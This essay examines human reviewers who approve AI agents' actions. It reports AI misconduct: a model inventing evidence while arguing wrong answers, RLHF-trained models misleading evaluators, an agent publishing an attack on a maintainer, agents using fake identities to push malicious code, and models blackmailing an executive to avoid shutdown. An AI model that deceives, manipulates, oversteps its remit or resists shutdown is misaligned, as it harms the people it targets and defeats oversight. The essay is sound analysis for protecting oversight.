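A weaker model's disagreement can warn the person of a possible error, even if its vote deserves little weight. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's tests, the errors of frontier and smaller models were barely correlated (0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so they would raise many false alarms.

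The appearance of disagreement can also mislead. Participants in Lee and Lee's study rated a group with one dissenter as more trustworthy than a unanimous group, by at least one standard deviation. A developer could add a token critic to make a product look well checked, and an agent that deliberately argues for a wrong answer could be mistaken for an independent adviser.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, a follow-up to the same experiment, Lee and Lee (2026) propose showing users whether agents share tools, memory or sources. They also propose requiring outside evidence before one agent may adopt another's view, and sometimes waiting before showing users that the agents agree. They have not yet tested these proposals. Labels about shared sources would help people who treat agreement as evidence, but would probably do less for those who feel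 outnumbered.

A custodian can also expose some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to two models separately, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' habit of saying yes, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the test. It cannot reveal the rest, because two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one give consistent answers. A custodian could use the same check by asking reviewers in separate sessions whether a change is safe to merge and whether it is unsafe.

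## Experiments in which an AI persuades someone of a wrong answer

A reviewer agent usually gives reasons for its verdict, and those reasons can change a custodian's mind even if no other agent agrees. Researchers have measured this effect by having an AI argue for answers they knew were wrong.

### A quiz with a persuader

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 Americans online. (An earlier version of the paper listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author.) Of the participants, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

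For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not give helpful input. They had two to three minutes per question and could not search the web. Everyone received £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and most persuasive humans earned another £10.

| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
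|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% of answers right. Compared with them, quiz takers got about a fifth fewer right when Claude argued for the wrong answer, and about a ninth fewer when a human did. Accuracy affected earnings only through the bonuses, so a wrong answer lowered someone's chance of winning £10 but did not cost them a fixed sum. Liu and colleagues give no separate figure for earnings.

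As an illustration, if persuasion had the same effect on a custodian who would otherwise catch 90% of dangerous requests, the catch rate would fall to about 71%. The chance of missing at least one of ten dangerous requests would rise from 65% to 97%. This assumes that an agent argues for every dangerous request as hard as Claude did.

The quiz takers paired with Claude also became overconfident. Those who worked alone were 66.5% confident on average, slightly less than their accuracy justified. Those paired with Claude were 78.9% confident but got only about 69% of all their questions right. Of those who gave an opinion at the end, 91% correctly said that their partner was an AI.

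One quiz question was whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. Claude, which had to argue for the wrong answer, said it was and mentioned documents from his monastery. When the quiz taker asked which documents, Claude cited a register in Erfurt and some early letters, apparently inventing both. A custodian who questions an agent in the same way may get only more false evidence.

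In a follow-up with 559 other people, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when it argued for wrong answers and raised it to 83.6% when it argued for right ones. On the questions in both studies, DeepSeek was more persuasive than the earlier human persuaders only when arguing for the wrong answer. That comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign people to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

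### How close the quiz comes to a custodian's job

Most studies of AI persuasion measure how far people agree with a political statement before and after a conversation. Such statements often have no correct answer, and people lose nothing by changing their minds. The quiz takers chose between a right and a wrong answer and could earn money by choosing correctly. Their partner usually knew the answer and might have had a different aim. A custodian deciding whether a command will delete customer records is in much the same position.

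Before approving a command, a custodian can inspect it, run a test or ask for a backup, while the quiz takers had only their own knowledge. But the quiz takers had been warned that their partner might not help, and about half of the arguments they heard were for the wrong answer. A custodian whose agents are nearly always right may be much less alert.

The quiz measured what a model can do when told to deceive, and gives little evidence of how often it would deceive unprompted. The researchers told Claude that the quiz was a game the partner had agreed to, and that lying was fine.

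In the experiments by Yan and by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, volunteers approved or refused actions that an agent proposed, but the researchers varied the prompts and rules, not how hard the agent argued. A more direct test would have an agent argue for a harmful action to someone who can refuse it.

### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest set of measurements comes from political conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

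| What changed | Difference in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one of about the same size | +3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with just "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
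| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds after it has learned from a large body of text. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in scale. With the reply-choosing method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A custodian therefore cannot assume that a small, cheap model will be a weak persuader.

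Tailoring had the smallest effect, despite widespread worry about it. The number of factual claims mattered much more. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions tested.

When the AI made more claims, it often made more false ones. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the instructions told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate with the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive.

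The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many supporting facts may run out of true ones. An agent could therefore mislead a custodian without aiming to deceive, because it has learned to give plenty of reasons.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against skilled people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and the researchers paid them to prepare, but the AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points further.

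The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared.

A custodian could copy this by limiting how much an agent may write in support of a request. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. A short limit could also cut out a fact that would have led the custodian to refuse. It would be safer to limit only the argument and leave the evidence, such as the exact command and the test results, open to inspection.

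People in the 2026 experiments were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

A confident tone may not be a reliable warning sign either. Liu and colleagues found that words such as "absolutely" and "completely" accounted for part of Claude's advantage in the quiz. But the newer models that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested used such words less often than their human opponents and were still more persuasive.

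### Manipulation with and without instructions

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation, which is influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, from rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro.

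Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. One group talked to an AI with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A second talked to an AI with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. A third read one-sided information on cards. In the finance experiment, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between the funds and could then stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their choice.

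In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the two versions often changed people's minds about equally. In finance, both versions were better than the cards at reversing people's preferences and getting them to stake their bonus, and there was no reliable difference between the two versions. A filter that flags manipulative language would therefore miss much of the influence an agent can have.

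Some tactics may have backfired. People whose AI partner appealed to fear or guilt changed their minds less often, while those whose partner sowed doubt about their surroundings did so more often. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

Results also varied by subject, and Gemini was least effective on health. There, the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. Participants found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because of built-in safeguards. How easily an agent persuades someone about investments may therefore be a poor guide to how easily it persuades a custodian about a database. Participants also made their own choices rather than approving actions the AI wanted to take.

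### Training on human approval

In these experiments, the AI was told to persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn to mislead people without being told to. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training models. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly.

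The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, people approved more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more correct. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work.

| Task | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
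|---|---|---|
| Reading, with ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming test closely resembles a custodian's review of an agent's code. The students typically checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. It learned to write programs that passed the students' own tests but failed harder ones. The faulty programs also became more tangled, which made them harder to check by reading. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the model's earlier ones, but judged them less accurately.

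Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code and cast serious doubt on this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In the reading task, the training software cut the texts so short that about 86–88% of questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that rated the answers did not see the texts at all. The model being trained therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could raise its ratings only by making its answers more convincing.

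Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general ratings, a newer model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they kept the newer model but shortened the texts as before and again hid them from the model that rated the answers, accuracy stayed close to chance, though training no longer raised the ratings while lowering accuracy. The original result seems to depend on details of the set-up.

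They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, which had been trained with about a third of the problems shortened. They also accept that training on approval can reward misleading people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real reviewers cannot check everything either. Many custodians are in that position, but the article did not give this reason. The study is best read as a warning about approval from people who cannot see the evidence, and as weak evidence about ordinary training.

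### Lies and honest mistakes

An agent may recommend a harmful action because it is pursuing some other goal or because it has misread the situation. In the quiz, Claude usually had the correct answer and argued against it. A coding agent that wrongly believes a database table is unused may argue just as fluently for deleting it, and the custodian will see much the same message as if the agent knew the table was in use.

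Tools that look for deliberate deception may miss these mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, it had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had purposely trained to write them. On the models in their own study, it did little better than guessing. A plausible reason is that a model that is simply wrong may contain no sign of a lie. But this is a single result, and the flaws in the study's training make it uncertain.

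The difference between honest mistakes and deception matters when a custodian checks only some of the work. If an agent makes honest mistakes, a random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate in the rest. A deceptive agent could behave well wherever it expects a check, so the sample has to be unpredictable. Asking the agent whether it is sure doesn't help in either case, and the custodian needs evidence that the agent did not produce, such as a test it has not seen.

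### Short conversations, small stakes and fading effects

The quiz lasted about half an hour, while a custodian may work with the same agents for months. Longer contact might help the custodian, since Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

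People can thus learn to distrust an unreliable AI, but they first have to notice that it is wrong. They had many chances to notice in the quiz, but a custodian has far fewer with an agent that misleads them once in a thousand requests.

The stakes were also small, as they were for Anthropic's testers. There is some evidence that persuasion works when people give up small amounts of real money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

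Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 political study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is reassuring about elections, but much less so about approvals, because a custodian needs to be persuaded only until they approve the action, and changing their mind later won't undo an irreversible one.

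Some earlier research found AI no more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared the two and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied widely with the context, and the analysis came out before the 2026 experiments. Even if the average still held, a custodian would still be at risk, because the human persuaders in the quiz also led people to wrong answers, and an agent that is only as persuasive as a person can make its case far more often.

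I think the strongest objection is that AI persuasion often does good. Liu and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. In Liu and colleagues' own quiz, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. A custodian who ignored every argument from an AI would avoid the harm but also lose the benefit.

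Whether listening pays depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much a mistake costs. If a mistake costs *r* times as much as a correct decision gains, listening pays on average as long as the share of wrong recommendations stays below

12.2 / (12.2 + 15.1*r*)

When both matter equally, the limit is about 45%. If a mistake matters ten times as much, the limit falls to 7.5%, and at a hundred times to 0.8%. These limits are probably too high, because people may follow bad advice more readily when they hear it less often. Even so, it seems a custodian can let an AI persuade them about changes that are easy to undo, but should want independent evidence before approving the deletion of a database.

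## Open-source maintainers put under pressure by AI agents

Open-source maintainers may have to argue with an AI in public, under their own names, whereas volunteers in a persuasion experiment never deal with the AI again. Anyone can read open-source software, reuse it and propose changes to it, and a maintainer decides which changes to accept. Some projects have only one maintainer, even though many other programs depend on the code. According to Scientific Python's *Elliott Sales de Andrade hired as Matplotlib Software Research Engineering Fellow*, much of the critical software behind science and industry is maintained mostly by volunteers, an arrangement that many projects cannot sustain in the long term.

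A maintainer's approval works much like a custodian's sign-off, except that the agents asking for it belong to strangers, so the maintainer can refuse their work but cannot switch them off. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that low-quality AI submissions were mainly hitting the most popular projects, which have the most people to deal with them. Maintainers of smaller projects feared they would be next.

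### A rejected change to Matplotlib

Shambaugh is one of the maintainers of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. His blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes what happened after he turned down an agent's work in February 2026.

The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small change that made one operation about 36% faster in its own test. Shambaugh closed the request without reviewing the code. Matplotlib required a human in the loop for new contributions and reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change, so that a newcomer could learn from it.

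According to Longterm Wiki, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name within about 40 minutes. It had searched his past contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, and presented this as proof of hypocrisy. It attributed his decision to ego and insecurity, then linked to the post under the closed request. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's own log of the episode, lists "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among its lessons learned.

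Shambaugh replied on the project's page that the attack was wholly inappropriate and would normally lead to an immediate ban. He added that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. The agent later posted an apology, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

Readers' reactions depended on where they came across the story. On the project's page, where they could see the whole exchange, the agent's comment drew 245 thumbs down and seven up. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw elsewhere sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. That is only his impression, but it fits the laboratory evidence that people are poor at spotting false claims in a fluent argument. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made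 up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and apologised.

The agent's main argument, that maintainers should judge the code and not who wrote it, is reasonable in general. Shambaugh and his colleagues later looked at the code and decided that the gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. But Shambaugh did not know this when he closed the request, so the policy alone has to justify the refusal. I think it does, because a beginner would have learned something from the task, while the agent's future work would not obviously have improved.

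He was also better prepared than most people to withstand the attack. He had already recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive person was after him. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and he had hours to spend that day on a public reply. He wrote in it that "the next thousand people won't be ready."

### An operator who told the agent not to ask

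The agent had a custodian of sorts, an anonymous operator who came forward about a week later and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own for long periods. The operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

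In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described supervising the agent through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had told the agent to keep a blog, partly so that the operator could read about its work there instead of receiving messages. The operator denied ordering the attack or seeing it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

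An OpenClaw agent follows a "soul document", a file of plain-English instructions about its character that the agent can edit. This agent's document called it a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down." It also contained a crude but clear rule against obnoxious behavior, which did not prevent the attack. Grazier's written ban on merging also failed until he enforced it on the server.

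Whether a person directed the attack is still disputed. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that there was no autonomous agent. As evidence for the first, he notes that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. It also produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the operator had an obvious motive to play down any involvement. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but noted that it is trivial to tell one to do it.

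I think the record of the agent's public activity is weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that software was running unattended, but the operator could have set off the attack with one short message that left no trace in the record. A full log of the operator's messages would be much better evidence.

In both versions, the operator failed to oversee the agent. If the operator is telling the truth, the one human who could have stopped the agent had told it to stop asking. If not, the operator wanted the attack, which is a case of capture. Either way, a volunteer who had never agreed to supervise the agent had to refuse it.

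### Invented colleagues in a British safety test

A government laboratory imposed a similar burden on a maintainer five months later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, normally against simulated targets. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

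Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That is not an estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and the conditions were unusual in several ways:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet.
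- It had switched off the developers' safety filters, in order to measure the models' full capability.
- In a number of runs, a misconfigured task led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its remit.
- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people.

The misconfiguration cannot explain every case, because in some runs the agent overstepped despite having the instructions it needed. AISI also could not say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

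Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated that last uncertainty by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe in its own assessment.

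Experts disagree about what to blame. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators did not authorise, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Both can be right, and for the maintainer it made little difference whether the agent thought he was real, because the messages he had to judge would have been the same.

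AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, but Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, helped him. According to Carrier Management (2026), Demir was looking for software projects to assist, partly to raise his profile. He read the proposed change, saw that it was malicious and posted a warning. Two accounts then contradicted him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Demir did not know that the same agent ran both, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He examined the code again, this time with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request on security grounds.

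The second account added no evidence, just as a copy of an adviser would add none, but Demir could discount it only if he knew where it came from. He resolved this by returning to the code, which the agent's arguments could not change.

AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". That vigilance was partly luck, since Demir had no duty to look. No one can know whether the maintainer would have refused without the warning. Anyone can inspect a proposed change to an open-source project, but an outsider like Demir would not see a founder's private queue of approvals.

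The institute was not watching closely. Its general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff then shut down every run within an hour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and other recent incidents. AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

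### How a lone maintainer came to share control

People put similar pressure on a maintainer before AI agents could, and with more success. Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools. For years one unpaid Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In 2021 a stranger using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes.

In spring 2022, other unfamiliar accounts began complaining on the project's mailing list about its slow progress. One wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. He added that Tan might have a bigger role in future. Another account expressed sympathy about his health and urged him to hand the project on.

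Tan gradually gained the power to accept changes and publish releases, and in early 2024 used it to add a backdoor into computers that ran the software. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March while investigating an unexplained slowdown, before the new version reached most of the systems it would have affected. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. Many people who have studied the messages suspect that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation, but this is also unproven.

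If Collin made a mistake, it was in sharing control of the project with Tan, not in approving a dangerous change. For about two years the changes he saw from Tan were mostly helpful, and a careful reviewer would have accepted them. The pressure on him was about who should control the project, which a catch rate does not measure. Collin was tired and overworked, he had no fellow maintainer to tell him that the complaints were out of proportion, and Tan, though a stranger, had earned some trust, so it was sensible to accept the offer of help.

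A custodian faces a similar decision when an agent with a good record asks for wider permissions. Every earlier approval may have been correct, and granting the request would shorten the queue. The XZ operation took someone more than two years of patient work on a single project. Agents could probably maintain many such relationships at once with little effort.

404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* describes a similar case, in which an unknown contributor repeatedly pushed the developers of F-Droid, an app store for Android phones, to include an update that would have made it less secure. F-Droid had several developers, and they did not give in. This one comparison is weak evidence that having colleagues helps maintainers resist pressure, especially as whoever ran the XZ operation was much more patient.

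### Threats against the person with the off switch

The agents that approached these maintainers had to work with public information. A custodian's own agents may be able to read the custodian's email.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested what 16 models from several companies might do with that kind of access by putting them in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive was going to shut it down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures are weak evidence of how often blackmail would occur in real offices.

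Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had not blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. However, models increasingly recognise tests, and this one is well known. Mythos 5, which is newer than Haiku 4.5, also still put improper pressure on a gatekeeper, though by deception rather than threats.

Another follow-up, *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025), tested ten models in a version of the scenario, and they chose blackmail in about 39% of runs on average. The rate fell to about 1% when an agent could take its objection to a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. If real agents behave likewise, giving them someone else to appeal to would take some pressure off the person who can stop them, but a founder working alone has no independent reviewer to offer.

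### Why pressure gathers on one gatekeeper

Anyone who wants to get past a sole gatekeeper has to persuade only one person, and usually knows who that is. Matplotlib's rule belonged to the whole project, but Shambaugh had closed the request, so the agent researched and attacked him. An agent can try again with almost no effort, while each attempt takes some of the gatekeeper's time.

Extra gatekeepers don't automatically help. Suppose, as an illustration, that a campaign of pressure has a 10% chance of wearing down any one maintainer. If three maintainers can each accept a change alone, the chance that at least one gives way is

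1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

which is worse than having a single maintainer. If two of the three have to agree, the chance that enough of them give way is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

This assumes that each person gives in or holds out independently of the others. In XZ Utils, the new maintainer could publish releases without Collin's agreement, so a release still needed only one person's approval.

Shambaugh's written policy let him refuse the change without debating its merits. The policy predated the agent's arrival, which made the charge of personal prejudice harder to support. His colleagues also defended the policy. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars agents from interacting with the project directly, and cites its core developers' limited time as one reason for rejecting poor AI contributions. A lone custodian could write similar rules in advance, such as never granting new permissions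 on the day an agent asks for them.

But a rule against agents works only on agents that can be recognised. Rathbun's profile revealed that it was an agent, but Demir thought the accounts in the British case were people. The defence in that case was to read the code and test it where it could do no damage, which takes far longer than applying a rule.

These cases may also make gatekeepers look stronger than they are. A maintainer who publicly refuses an agent makes news, but one who unknowingly accepts malicious code does not, at least until someone finds it. Freund found the XZ backdoor almost by accident. We therefore can't estimate from two successful refusals how often maintainers resist. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is a reason not to assume that maintainers usually do.

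## A gatekeeper with a stake: Andy Ayrey and Truth Terminal

The maintainers had no reason to want the agents that approached them to succeed. But a custodian who built or profits from the agents they oversee usually has one, so the custodian can be captured without any pressure.

A custodian is captured by attachment when they come to care about the system and treat its wishes as reasons to approve. They are captured by a private stake when they gain money or reputation if the agents do well, though they may feel nothing for the agents. An outsider can also take over the custodian's accounts or credentials and approve requests in the custodian's name, while the custodian's own judgement remains sound.

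Andy Ayrey screens the posts of Truth Terminal, an AI persona on the social network X. Helm describes him as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. He has been exposed to all three risks and has been unusually open about his position, but no source shows that he approved a post for money or gave in to the bot against his better judgement.

### What he let through

In early 2024 Ayrey set up endless automated conversations between two copies of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. Dodge's profile *Slop World*, which draws on interviews with Ayrey, reports that the two copies produced 9,000 conversations. In one, they invented a mock religion around an obscene image from the early internet.

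Ayrey then trained an openly available Llama model, though accounts of the training material differ. He told Dodge that he wanted a copy of himself, but a coding error filled the data with things he had said that made Claude refuse. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events, describes the material as about 500 of the strangest conversations between the models, plus a paper he had written. The resulting model was crude, funny and attention-seeking, and he gave it an X account in mid-2024.

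Truth Terminal wrote its own posts. Lazar (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that Ayrey chose which messages it answered and filtered out racism but allowed sexual content. IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding* quotes him as checking for "isms and infohazards". An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. He has mentioned other posts he would not allow but has not described them, so nobody can work out what share of harmful posts he caught.

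Ayrey said he did not put messages into the bot's prompts. But he told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selected among the model's possible continuations and steered towards novelty. Both statements can be true, since someone can shape a persona without writing its words. Selecting also exposes the selector to the most captivating output. In the political experiments described earlier, choosing the most persuasive of several replies made an AI more persuasive.

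### A price on every post

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin in the summer of 2024. That October, an unknown person created GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency that trades on a joke or trend) inspired by the bot's posts. A user invited the bot to share its wallet address to receive some GOAT. The bot shared the address and also endorsed the coin. When the price reached 52 cents, the bot's 1.93 million tokens were worth $1 million.

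Ayrey personally held 1.25 million. He said in a statement quoted in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* that others had given them to him and that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers. He had made no trades since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for trading to be fair. He also controlled the bot's wallet and promised to leave its holdings alone until a transparent process was in place.

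On 20 October the bot misspelled "groups". Some traders took the mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts, and the price fell nearly 60% to 21 cents, as The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports. At those prices, the value of Ayrey's own tokens fell by about $390,000. His promise not to trade kept him from exploiting advance knowledge of a post, but he still had a financial reason to care how the post affected the price.

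A stake can also make a custodian more careful, as it probably does for a founder whose own database is at risk. Much depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose that approving a harmless action gains the custodian 1 unit, that approving a harmful one causes 100 units of damage, and that the custodian bears a share *s* of that damage. Approval then pays the custodian as long as the chance of harm is below

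1 / (1 + 100*s*)

A custodian who bears all the damage should refuse anything with more than about a 1% chance of harm. If other people bear nine-tenths of the damage, the custodian can benefit from approving actions with up to about a 9% chance of harm. Memecoins are closer to the second case, because strangers who buy after an exciting post bear most of the losses. Even an honest custodian can drift towards the looser standard.

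Ayrey's reported criteria did not cover posts that could move a price. Dodge reports that the bot once promoted a token because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. It is unclear whether Ayrey approved that post or missed it. He eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with cryptocurrency, which was sensible, but he did so only after the money had come in.

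### The hijacked account

Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money. Lazar called this pointless, because the bot could act only through Ayrey, who presumably wouldn't be fooled by instructions written to trick a language model.

Four days after Lazar's article, hackers had control of Ayrey's X account. They used it to promote a fraudulent token named after his Infinite Backrooms website, according to Thuo (2024), in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*. The token reached a market value of $25 million before falling 98%, and the hackers made about $600,000. Thuo blames a SIM swap, in which a criminal gets a phone company to transfer the victim's number and then receives the victim's login codes. Thuo gave this explanation on the day of the hack, and it remains unconfirmed.

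A month later ZachXBT, an investigator of cryptocurrency fraud, linked the break-in to a series of others that included the accounts of McDonald's and the singer Usher. The Defiant's *Fortnite Player Gambles Away $3.5M From Memecoin Rug Pulls* reports that he accused a former professional video game player of organising them. If he was right, the thieves wanted accounts that people trusted, as Ayrey's had become, and had no particular interest in AI.

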